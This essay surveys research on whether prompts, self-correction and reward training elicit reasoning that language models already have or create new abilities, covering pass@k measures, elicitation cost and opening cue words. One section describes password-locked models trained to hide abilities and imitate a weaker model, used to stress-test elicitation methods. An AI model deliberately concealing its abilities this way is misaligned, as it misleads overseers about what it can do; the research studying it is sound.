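# Do prompting and self-correction give language models new reasoning, or call up what training already put there?

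## How language models are prompted, corrected and trained

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on trillions of words, and people then use it to answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Many models solve more problems when the user tells them to work step by step, shows them a few worked examples, or asks them to check their first answer. Further training in which a program marks answers right or wrong also raises scores. Researchers disagree about whether these methods give the model a new way of reasoning or call up one that earlier training had already put there. A related puzzle is that when someone changes one rule of a familiar problem, models often still give the answer that fits the original version.

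### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text x as a product of these single steps:

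P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T the last, and the bar means "given". Each later factor depends on the tokens before it, so a single early word can change the rest of the text. Because the program draws tokens at random, it can give a correct solution to a question on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable tokens more often.

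The probabilities come from the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, each adjustment makes the token that came next in the training text a little more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token and not yet to follow instructions or earn rewards. A base model treats a question as text to continue. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reward training, Verma (2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

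That quiz list is an everyday example of a prior, the probability a model gives an answer or a pattern before taking the details of the present problem into account. One question following another is a common pattern, so it starts with a high probability, whatever the user wanted. Particular answers have priors too. If a riddle appears on thousands of web pages with the same solution, that solution starts with a much higher probability than other answers whenever a similar riddle comes up. This helps when the riddle is the same but can mislead the model when someone has changed one of its conditions.

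Recent base models have often been trained on worked reasoning, though the name "base model" may suggest otherwise. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete training history of a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The developers first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in this stage to prepare the models for later ones. A last stage on long documents completed the base model. All three stages use next-token prediction, so Olmo 3 Base fits the definition of a base model, even though its training text contained a good deal of step-by-step reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues add that the other open models researchers usually use to study reward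 training come without their training data, which makes it hard to say what those base models had already been trained on.

### Training after the base model

Post-training is everything developers do to a model's weights after the base model is complete. Lambert illustrates its effect by giving two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both name George W. Bush, but only the post-trained model gives a usable answer. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with text about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

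Post-training usually combines several methods. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to requests paired with good responses, so the model learns to answer a request where a base model would just continue the text. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to produce responses rated more highly by people, or by a second model trained to predict people's choices.

Reward training is reinforcement learning in which answers that pass an automatic check become more likely. Suppose a problem, taken from Lambert, asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes a solution, a program extracts the final number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the solution against a set of tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe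 the aim as maximising the expected reward over the model's own answers. In practice, the training software samples several answers to each problem, marks them, and adjusts the weights so that the correct ones become more probable and the wrong ones less so. It then repeats this, sometimes making hundreds of passes over the same problems. In this basic form, nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, and only the result of each attempt is checked.

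This procedure works only when some sampled answers to a problem succeed and others fail, because otherwise there is no better attempt to favour. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, according to Lambert. Verma ran into the same limit when training a model to use a search engine. At first all its queries were malformed, so every attempt scored the same, and the reward stayed flat until a short round of instruction tuning on a few hundred examples enabled the model to produce some well-formed queries.

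Reward training is not necessarily limited to strengthening what a model already does. Because sampling is random, a model can happen to produce a useful combination of steps that no demonstration contained, and once training has made that combination common, later attempts can build on it. How often this happens is an empirical question. The cleanest comparisons apply reward training directly to a base model, without instruction tuning first, and Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero, a variant of Olmo 3, for that purpose.

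### Prompts, examples and written steps

A prompt is the input text that a person or program gives to a model. It may contain a question alone, instructions for answering it, or worked examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced the usual names for prompts with different numbers of examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically between 10 and 100 in their tests. For translation, an example would be an English sentence with its French version, and the prompt would end with an English sentence for the model to translate.

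Researchers call the resulting improvement in-context learning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) defines this as learning new tasks from examples in the input without any change to the model's parameters, or weights. The word "learning" implies more than this definition can guarantee. Brown and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that their terms left open whether the model learns a task from scratch while reading the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

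A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved problem about tennis balls with only its final answer, the model answered 27 for the apples. When the tennis-ball solution included its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The written steps help because the 3 becomes part of the input for every later prediction, so the network no longer has to get from the question to the answer in a single step. Models that have had heavy reward training usually write such steps without being asked, and on hard problems the steps can run to thousands of tokens.

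### Revising an answer

In self-correction, a model produces an answer and then revises it. The information available for the revision matters most. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has no outside information on whether its answer was right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of this procedure. In the shorter version, the model gets a second prompt to review the question and its answer and produce a revised response. In the longer version, the same model also writes a critique before revising.

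External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a proof checker's output or a person's remark. Telling the model only that its answer is wrong also counts, because this rules out an answer the model might not have ruled out alone. An experiment that asks the model to retry only the questions it got wrong is therefore giving external feedback, even if the prompt is worded neutrally. Stav and colleagues also point out that gains with external feedback need not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

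Prompting and both forms of correction leave the model's weights unchanged, so instructions and examples have no effect on a later conversation that omits them. Innocenti and Achour study a theory in which text in the prompt affects part of the network as if it had changed the weights there, but the stored weights stay the same. Reward training changes the weights, so its effects persist even when the prompt is plain.

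Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, offer a compact way to compare the two kinds of intervention. They split a response to a prompt x into its opening words c and the continuation y:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

An experimenter can supply the opening of a response and let the model continue, which holds the opening fixed without changing the model's weights. Reward training could make a good opening more frequent, or it could change how the model continues after a given opening. The first looks like better selection among things the model could already do, while the second leaves more room for new reasoning.

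### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer to a problem is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually average both over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied both measures to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. The higher figure relies on tests to pick out the working program, so a user without tests would not get that benefit.

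Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives an erratic estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers among them, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every group of k answers that one could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of wrong answers. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups and 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A tempting shortcut is to put the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. It gives 67% here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) names two conditions for the proper estimator: the n answers must be independent draws for the same prompt, and n must be reasonably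 large relative to k.

When the true success rate p is known, pass@k is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model uses a successful method in 2% of its attempts at a problem. Most users would never suspect that the model had the method, but it would appear at least once in a batch of 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. If training then raises pass@1 from 2% to 80%, pass@256 barely changes because it was already close to 100%.

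The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In Verma's own experiments, reward training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three points. When k is large, a model is more likely to reach the right answer to a math problem at least once through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read a subset of solutions by hand. Researchers still disagree about what a high pass@k shows about a model's abilities.

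One view is that prompts, revision and reward training mostly make a model use abilities from its earlier training more often. Yue and colleagues reach that conclusion for the reward training they examined. Another view is that some of these methods give a model strategies it could not carry out before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence for this from reward training combined with guidance from a teacher, which raised pass@256 as well as pass@1.

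## What counts as activating a behaviour and what counts as acquiring one

Researchers who disagree about whether a method gives a model new reasoning may mean different things by "new". A model could gain a new elementary operation, such as carrying a digit in long addition. It could gain a new combination of operations it already performs, such as turning a counting problem into a factoring problem and then factoring. Or it could gain a new habit of using those operations at certain points, such as checking a solution by substituting it into the equation before answering.

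Suppose a model correctly substitutes its solution back into an equation whenever a user asks, but never does so unasked. If training then makes it check every equation, it has acquired a new habit of using an operation it could already perform. Two researchers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the model has learned to reason in a new way.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for this pattern in reward-trained models that solve physics problems. The starting models were already well past the base-model stage and wrote long chains of thought. Yang randomly drew 40 problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of eight attempts and the reward-trained model had solved more often. For each problem, a language model compared a correct solution from the reward-trained model with a wrong one from the starting model and identified the decisive step.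 A second reader then searched for that step in the starting model's other attempts. On 12 problems, the two solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in grading. The other problems yielded 26 decisive steps, all of which appeared in the starting model's attempts.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because the starting model had solved each problem at least once and presumably used the step when it did. Its wrong attempts are stronger evidence, because they also stated the step but in 17 of the 26 cases did not carry it through. On these problems, the starting model already used the operations, and training made it more reliable at following them to the end.

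### What a model can practically produce

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the boundary at what a model can produce in practice. A language model gives some probability to nearly every possible text, so if any probability above zero counted as having an ability, training could hardly ever add one. Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creation when it enlarges the set. These terms correspond closely to activation and acquisition.

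Their mathematics shows how large a gain can be without anything new. Reward training often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Under such a penalty, the best distribution over responses y to a prompt x is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a correct method starts out 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one, and only the correct method earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the correct method's probability relative to the wrong one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The correct method is then about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, although training has only reweighted responses that the model could already give.

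A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, and the probability of one that never appears in a sample hardly rises, because training has no success to reward. Li and Liu describe some behaviours as lying behind a barrier. For example, a long proof may need a series of steps that are each unlikely, so that even a large sample contains no complete proof. Getting past the barrier requires a method that preserves partial successes, such as searching over intermediate steps, rewarding those steps, or using outside tools.

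Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to estimate accessible support, and that it depends on the sampling settings, the marking method and the computing budget. Researchers therefore use several indirect tests. They check whether the untrained model ever finds the solution, how much training it takes to bring out the behaviour, whether the network already contains the relevant feature, and whether the behaviour carries over to cases that training cannot have covered.

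### Sampling reach and lucky answers

The most common test is pass@k on the untrained model. For example, *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses k = 8 to test whether a model's likely outputs include a correct reasoning path.

Eight samples can miss a rare behaviour. The method from the earlier example, which a model uses in 2% of its attempts, will appear in only about 15% of batches of eight. Yang rechecked 121 physics problems that only the reward-trained model had solved in eight attempts, and the starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Token limits can also hide abilities. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested small models on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7% when the limit was raised from about 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most attempts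 under the lower limit had run out of tokens before stating an answer.

Large samples have the opposite problem, because short numerical answers can be right by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* illustrates this with probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries per problem, the starting model solved every one. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve about 97% of them within 100 tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for this reason, but with so few tries, sampling can still miss the 2% method more than half the time.

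How often a correct answer comes from luck depends on the model and the problems. For *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read 270 solutions whose correct final answer had appeared only once among a model's samples. They expected luck to be most common in this group. They judged 44% fully correct and 16% clear false positives that used the wrong method. Most of the rest contained minor mistakes or left out steps.

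In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) detected guesses without reading every solution. They cut a chain of thought at successive points, let the model finish it 128 times from each point, and measured how often it reached the right answer. In a sound solution, this success rate usually rises when the model completes a difficult step, while in a guess it stays near zero until the very end and then jumps. On the 2024 AIME, these late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and in none from the much larger Qwen3-32B. Removing these solutions noticeably lowered the small models' pass@k scores.

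*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Random guessing stops counting once τ exceeds the chance of guessing correctly. But the threshold also excludes rare successes that involve sound reasoning. At τ = 0.2, the 2% method counts as absent, although it is the kind of latent behaviour the test is meant to find. Cover@τ is therefore better for measuring how reliable an ability is than for showing whether it exists.

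Checking the reasoning itself would avoid this trade-off. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@k, which counts a sample as a success only if the final answer is correct and a second language model accepts the chain of thought. The measure's value depends on whether the second model detects bad reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested this by editing 720 correct solutions to damage the reasoning and the answer separately. The table gives the share of solutions accepted by each of three judges, including R1-distill, which Wen and colleagues had used.

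| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the reasoning, answer still correct | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted measurably to a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 responded mainly to a wrong answer, and were more likely to accept one when the error ran through the whole solution, so that the reasoning agreed with the answer. The edits were small, and a lenient reader might forgive some of them as slips, but leniency would not explain that increase.

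On an older generation of models, CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points lower than pass@64 on average. On current models of up to 9 billion weights, the difference was 4.1 points, so the extra check now changes little. The audit covered only mathematics and did not include the strongest available judges, which might do better. For now, sampling gives good evidence that a behaviour was latent when someone has read the solutions, or when the answer is too long to guess.

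Another safeguard is to require many correct answers, which makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests for an exact count at many different lengths. A guesser with a one-in-four chance at each length would have less than one chance in a thousand of being right on more than half of 49 lengths. This method requires a task that comes in many closely related versions.

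### The cost of access

A behaviour that the weights already support should take little training to bring out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much it takes. The researchers first measure the gap between a pretrained model's score on a task and its score after full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. They then train only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters and see how much of the gap this recovers.

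Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, though even the most parameter-efficient standard methods train several orders of magnitude more. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered fits a logistic curve, rising slowly at first as more parameters are trained, then steeply, then levelling off. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, as well as for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

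A hundred numbers are probably too few to encode a whole method of solving problems, so they most likely direct the network towards something it already had. The paper offers the relation only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching. The 50% figure is also the best case for such small sets, and the abilities behind the rest of the gap may not have been as easy to elicit.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the cost in bits of information. Before the model trains on an example, they calculate how many bits it would take to encode the correct label using the model's current predictions. A label that the model expected takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up how much more these labels cost than new examples cost the finished model:

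EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

In this formula, ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for input xᵢ under the weights θᵢ₋₁ just before training on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the average loss on new examples under the final weights. If the losses on four labels are 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the final model's average loss on new examples is 1 bit, the EDL is 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits.

Donoway and colleagues use simple theoretical cases to show why activation should need few examples. Suppose a model already has 1,000 candidate rules for a task, and one training example fits only one of them. That example removes about 10 bits of uncertainty and can improve performance on the whole task. Teaching 100 unrelated concepts takes many more examples. If each concept needs at least one and examples arrive at random, it takes about 519 on average for all 100 concepts to appear. With random labels, the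 expected EDL is zero however long training lasts, because nothing in them can help the model on new examples.

In experiments on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning, *Bits That Count* finds that eliciting a behaviour takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In some cases a single example produced a large part of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

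If a model needs very little training information to produce a behaviour, that does not prove the behaviour was already there. A four-digit door code contains only about 13 bits, so a model could learn one it had never seen from very little information. Some early gains also come from learning the expected answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. When a behaviour takes a lot of information to produce, the reason may be the training method rather than a missing ability. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates smaller than one kilobyte often came close to full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models.

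### Looking inside the network

Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour in the untrained network would be more direct. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the network's internal activity. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict which outside capabilities a user's request called for. They labelled each request by its source, the transformation it required and its effect on the world. The probes predicted all three labels correctly for 94% of 920 test requests, before the model had begun its response. They worked best on layers between about a fifth and half of the way through the network.

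So the network had information about what a request required before it began to answer. It may still have been unable to meet the requirement, and it may not have used the information, since a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in producing the response. A better test would be to change the internal feature and check whether the behaviour changes. To find out when the feature arose, researchers would also have to compare the model before and after training, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has already been through instruction tuning.

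### Transfer to unseen cases

A model that has memorised solutions should fail on problems that its training could not have included. To guarantee that the problems are new, some researchers choose them by date. Taşaltı and colleagues used problems from a Turkish mathematics olympiad held on 16 May 2026, after the release of every model they tested. Other researchers generate problems with a program. *Beyond Pass@k* trained models on simple equations and polynomial multiplication, then tested them on integration.

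Such precautions matter because a model may remember older problems. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in their experiments, needed only a few tries to solve many problems from older benchmarks. They could not tell whether those problems were easy for the model or had been in its training data.

Success on new problems is good evidence that a model did not memorise the answers, but it does not show when the model learned the method. A problem written last week may need a technique that appears in thousands of older solutions. Researchers therefore need to run the same test on the model from before the training being studied, with the same instructions and enough attempts. Failure on new problems is also hard to interpret, because the model may have acquired a real strategy that is too narrow to solve them.

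### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

These tests would be easier to judge on a model in which researchers had hidden an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced a way to do this by fine-tuning a model to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could then try to recover the abilities without the password and compare the results with what they knew the model could do.

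In a talk about *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers reported that training on eight examples restored most of the hidden performance on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A multiple-choice test needed somewhat more training, because each example supplied only about one token of information. Training on part of the locked material also unlocked much of the rest. We should therefore expect activation to produce broad transfer after narrow training, so such transfer does not by itself show that a model has acquired a new behaviour.

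In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built ordinary password-locked models and models locked with a new method based on circuit-breaking, a training technique that makes hidden abilities harder to recover than a standard password lock does. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which alters the network's internal activity while it runs.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a code-generation task, where the model had to write a long answer, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. Prompting therefore missed an ability that was certainly there. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Abilities that are latent for ordinary reasons may be easier to reach than ones researchers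 have hidden on purpose. Still, failed prompting or steering is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

### Three hard cases

A program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a one in 10⁴⁷⁰ chance of writing any given 100-token proof, so on the strictest reading it already "has" the proof. But the proof is outside its accessible support, because no practical sample would contain it. If the program prints only random digits and the task has a two-digit answer, it will soon pass a test that checks just the answer. It will also appear to transfer, because its success rate is the same on old and new problems. Checking the reasoning, or comparing the success rate with chance, would show that it is guessing.

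A model that can do every step of a proof but almost never combines them is harder to classify. Suppose the proof has 20 steps, and the model carries out each one correctly when asked about it separately. When it works alone, it picks the right next step one time in ten, so it completes the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a general instruction such as "work backwards from the goal" is enough to produce the proof, the model already had the strategy. If the prompt has to list the 20 steps in order, the prompt has supplied the combination. In that case, training the model to find such sequences by itself would count as acquisition, even though it could already do each step.

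Real cases can fall between activating a behaviour and acquiring one. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought, and as little as the first 20% enabled them to solve problems they had not solved alone. The weaker models could evidently do much of the remaining work, but the opening had supplied an idea they had not produced themselves.

Suppose the prompt invents an operator, defining a ⊕ b as 2a + b, and asks for 3 ⊕ 4. A model may correctly answer 10 even though the operator appears nowhere in its training data. It had already learned multiplication, addition and how to apply a stated definition during training, and the prompt supplied only the new rule. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can follow new definitions, and a fair comparison has to give the untrained model the same definition. The harder case, in which a familiar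 symbol takes on a new meaning, is discussed later with the changed-rule problems.

### Working definitions

From here on, a reasoning strategy is a way of working through problems, such as checking a result or splitting a task, rather than a single fact or answer. A latent behaviour is one that a model's weights already support but that the model seldom shows by default. Activation means making a latent behaviour appear, whether by a prompt, an opening word or light training. A new habit of using a strategy counts as activation if the model could already carry out that strategy when asked.

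Acquisition means gaining a strategy that the model could not previously carry out under any practical way of asking. This includes general instructions, worked examples of other problems, a few hundred samples, and enough tokens to finish, but not prompts that contain the solution or its plan. A new combination of old operations can therefore count as acquisition. Light training can activate an old strategy or teach a simple new one, so a behaviour that appears after light training could be either activated or acquired.

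Acquisition is harder to establish than activation. A few sound solutions from the untrained model show that it could already use a strategy, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it could not. Any claim of acquisition therefore depends on which prompts, sample sizes and kinds of light training researchers have tried.

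## How instructions and opening words call up reasoning

In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that worked solutions in a prompt could lead a model to write a chain of thought and solve more problems. Later researchers got chains of thought with less in the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima and colleagues, 2022) replaced the solutions with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou dropped that sentence too. They changed the decoding, the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities, so that the model continued from several first tokens. Some of these continuations contained reasoning that did not appear when the most probable token was always picked, as is usual.

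A worked solution could teach a model something about how to solve a problem, but a sentence with no mathematics in it can hardly do that, and a different first token even less so. Wang and colleagues came close to testing the smallest possible change when they studied cues, the words or short strings at the start of a response that change what kind of text follows.

### Two tokens at the start of a response

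The study began with a pattern in how Olmo-3-7B, the smaller Olmo 3 base model, answered MATH-500, a test set of 500 mathematics problems. Half of the correct responses began with a period and a blank line, compared with 14% of the wrong ones. On problems where the model sometimes used this opening and sometimes another, responses with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often. Differences in problem difficulty therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the pattern.

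To test whether the opening itself mattered, Wang and colleagues split each response into its opening c and its continuation, as described earlier, and supplied the opening themselves. Any change in accuracy therefore had to come from the opening.

They searched for good openings without using any correct answers. First, they listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to produce, averaged over 100 training problems. Then they had the model continue each opening 16 times on each of 30 problems and measured how far the final answers agreed. The measure was Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits if all 16 differ. The search picks the opening with the lowest average entropy:

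c* = argmin over c of (1/|D|) × Σₓ H(p̂_c(· | x))

Here D is the set of 30 problems and p̂_c(· | x) is the distribution of final answers to problem x after opening c. For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", which gave an entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits with no cue. Low entropy does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. It was a good guide in this case, since the best of 500 openings scored only 1.1 points higher on MATH-500 than the selected one. For Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba, the search selected "Alright" followed by a comma.

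The table gives pass@1 in percent for each base model without a cue, the same model with its cue, and a version produced by reward training directly from the base model. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, AMC is an American mathematics contest like the AIME, and HumanEval contains the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate Codex.

| Test | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, reward-trained | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, reward-trained |
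|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

Two tokens raised Olmo's score on MATH-500 as much as reward training did. On the harder AIME problems, they closed only about half of the gap with the reward-trained model. The section on reward training describes a test of "Alright" on harder problems. The cue chosen for Qwen on mathematics problems slightly lowered the model's score on code.

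In one MATH-500 problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. When the response opened with "Answer", Olmo gave 1002 and stopped after five tokens. When the response opened with "Okay", Olmo restated the problem, worked through it and reached the correct answer, 1251.

The prompt in these Olmo tests already told the model to solve the problem step by step. With that instruction alone, accuracy was 42%, partly because the prompt also asked for a line starting with "Answer:" and many responses went straight to that line. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 39% without an opening cue and 68% with one. For Olmo, the instruction and the examples both called up reasoning less reliably than a suitable opening did.

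Repeated sampling suggests that the cue mostly made existing successes more frequent. Olmo's pass@16 on MATH-500 was 94.0% without the cue and 95.4% with it. Olmo also produced the opening unprompted about one time in seven, so specifying it takes only about three bits of information, far too few to describe a way of solving problems.

Reward training had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues then had one model write the opening and the other continue. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the reward-trained model's openings, while the reward-trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's. On this test, nearly all of the gain from reward training came from how the response began.

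### Is the gain only extra length?

The cue made Olmo's responses longer, from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, and more tokens mean more computation. But two comparisons suggest that the added length isn't the only reason the word "Okay" matters. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the cue's and still scored below the model with no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut off all responses at the same number of tokens, the cue was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

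They also gave the model more computation without a cue by sampling it several times and taking the most frequent answer. It needed nine samples and 6.7 times as many tokens to match a single response with the cue.

The opening also changed the content of the responses. Phrases such as "let me check" or "verify" appeared in 97% of the responses that opened with "Okay" after the blank line, but in only 5% of those that opened with "To". The "To" responses were shorter and more like a textbook, and they still reached 57%. So the base model had at least two ways of working through a problem, and the opening influenced which one it used.

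The model scored 76.6% with only the period and blank line, because it then usually wrote "Okay" itself. Adding a random word after the blank line lowered accuracy to between 33% and 47%. In a separate test, the model scored 38% with no cue, about 70% with "Okay" inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, and 30% or less with it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth. By then, the earlier text had apparently led the model into another kind of response.

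None of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy appreciably. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote out solutions by default, the best openings added two or three points. If a cue works by calling up behaviour from training, it should fail where that behaviour is absent and add little where it is already the default. The Llama result fits this explanation, but the search covered a limited set of openings, so a better one may exist.

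### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

An obvious explanation for why "Okay" works as a cue for Olmo is that it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the midtraining data. These traces are worked solutions written by other models. But this correlation doesn't rule out other explanations. "Okay" might work because of its ordinary meaning or because it naturally introduces a pause for thought.

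Wang and colleagues therefore changed the text and trained the model again. They took Olmo-3-7B at the end of pretraining and ran three shortened midtrainings from it, each on 10 billion tokens. The first run used the original text. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. All three runs used the same starting weights, document order, training settings and random seed.

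The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent after each run. Every opening word follows a period and a blank line.

| Opening | Original text | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, with "Okay," marking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

After training on the original text, the model tended to follow "Chicken" with something about chicken. When asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression", worked through the problem and got it right. In ordinary sentences, it still used the word to mean the bird or the food.

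This is causal evidence because the researchers set the association themselves and kept the other training conditions the same. Nothing in the meaning of "chicken" helps with algebra, so the word must have gained its effect from the text that followed it in training. The change in "Okay" also supports this. After "Okay," had labeled questions in training, the model responded to it by asking a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. "Hmm" kept its effect, so the edit had not simply damaged the model's mathematical ability.

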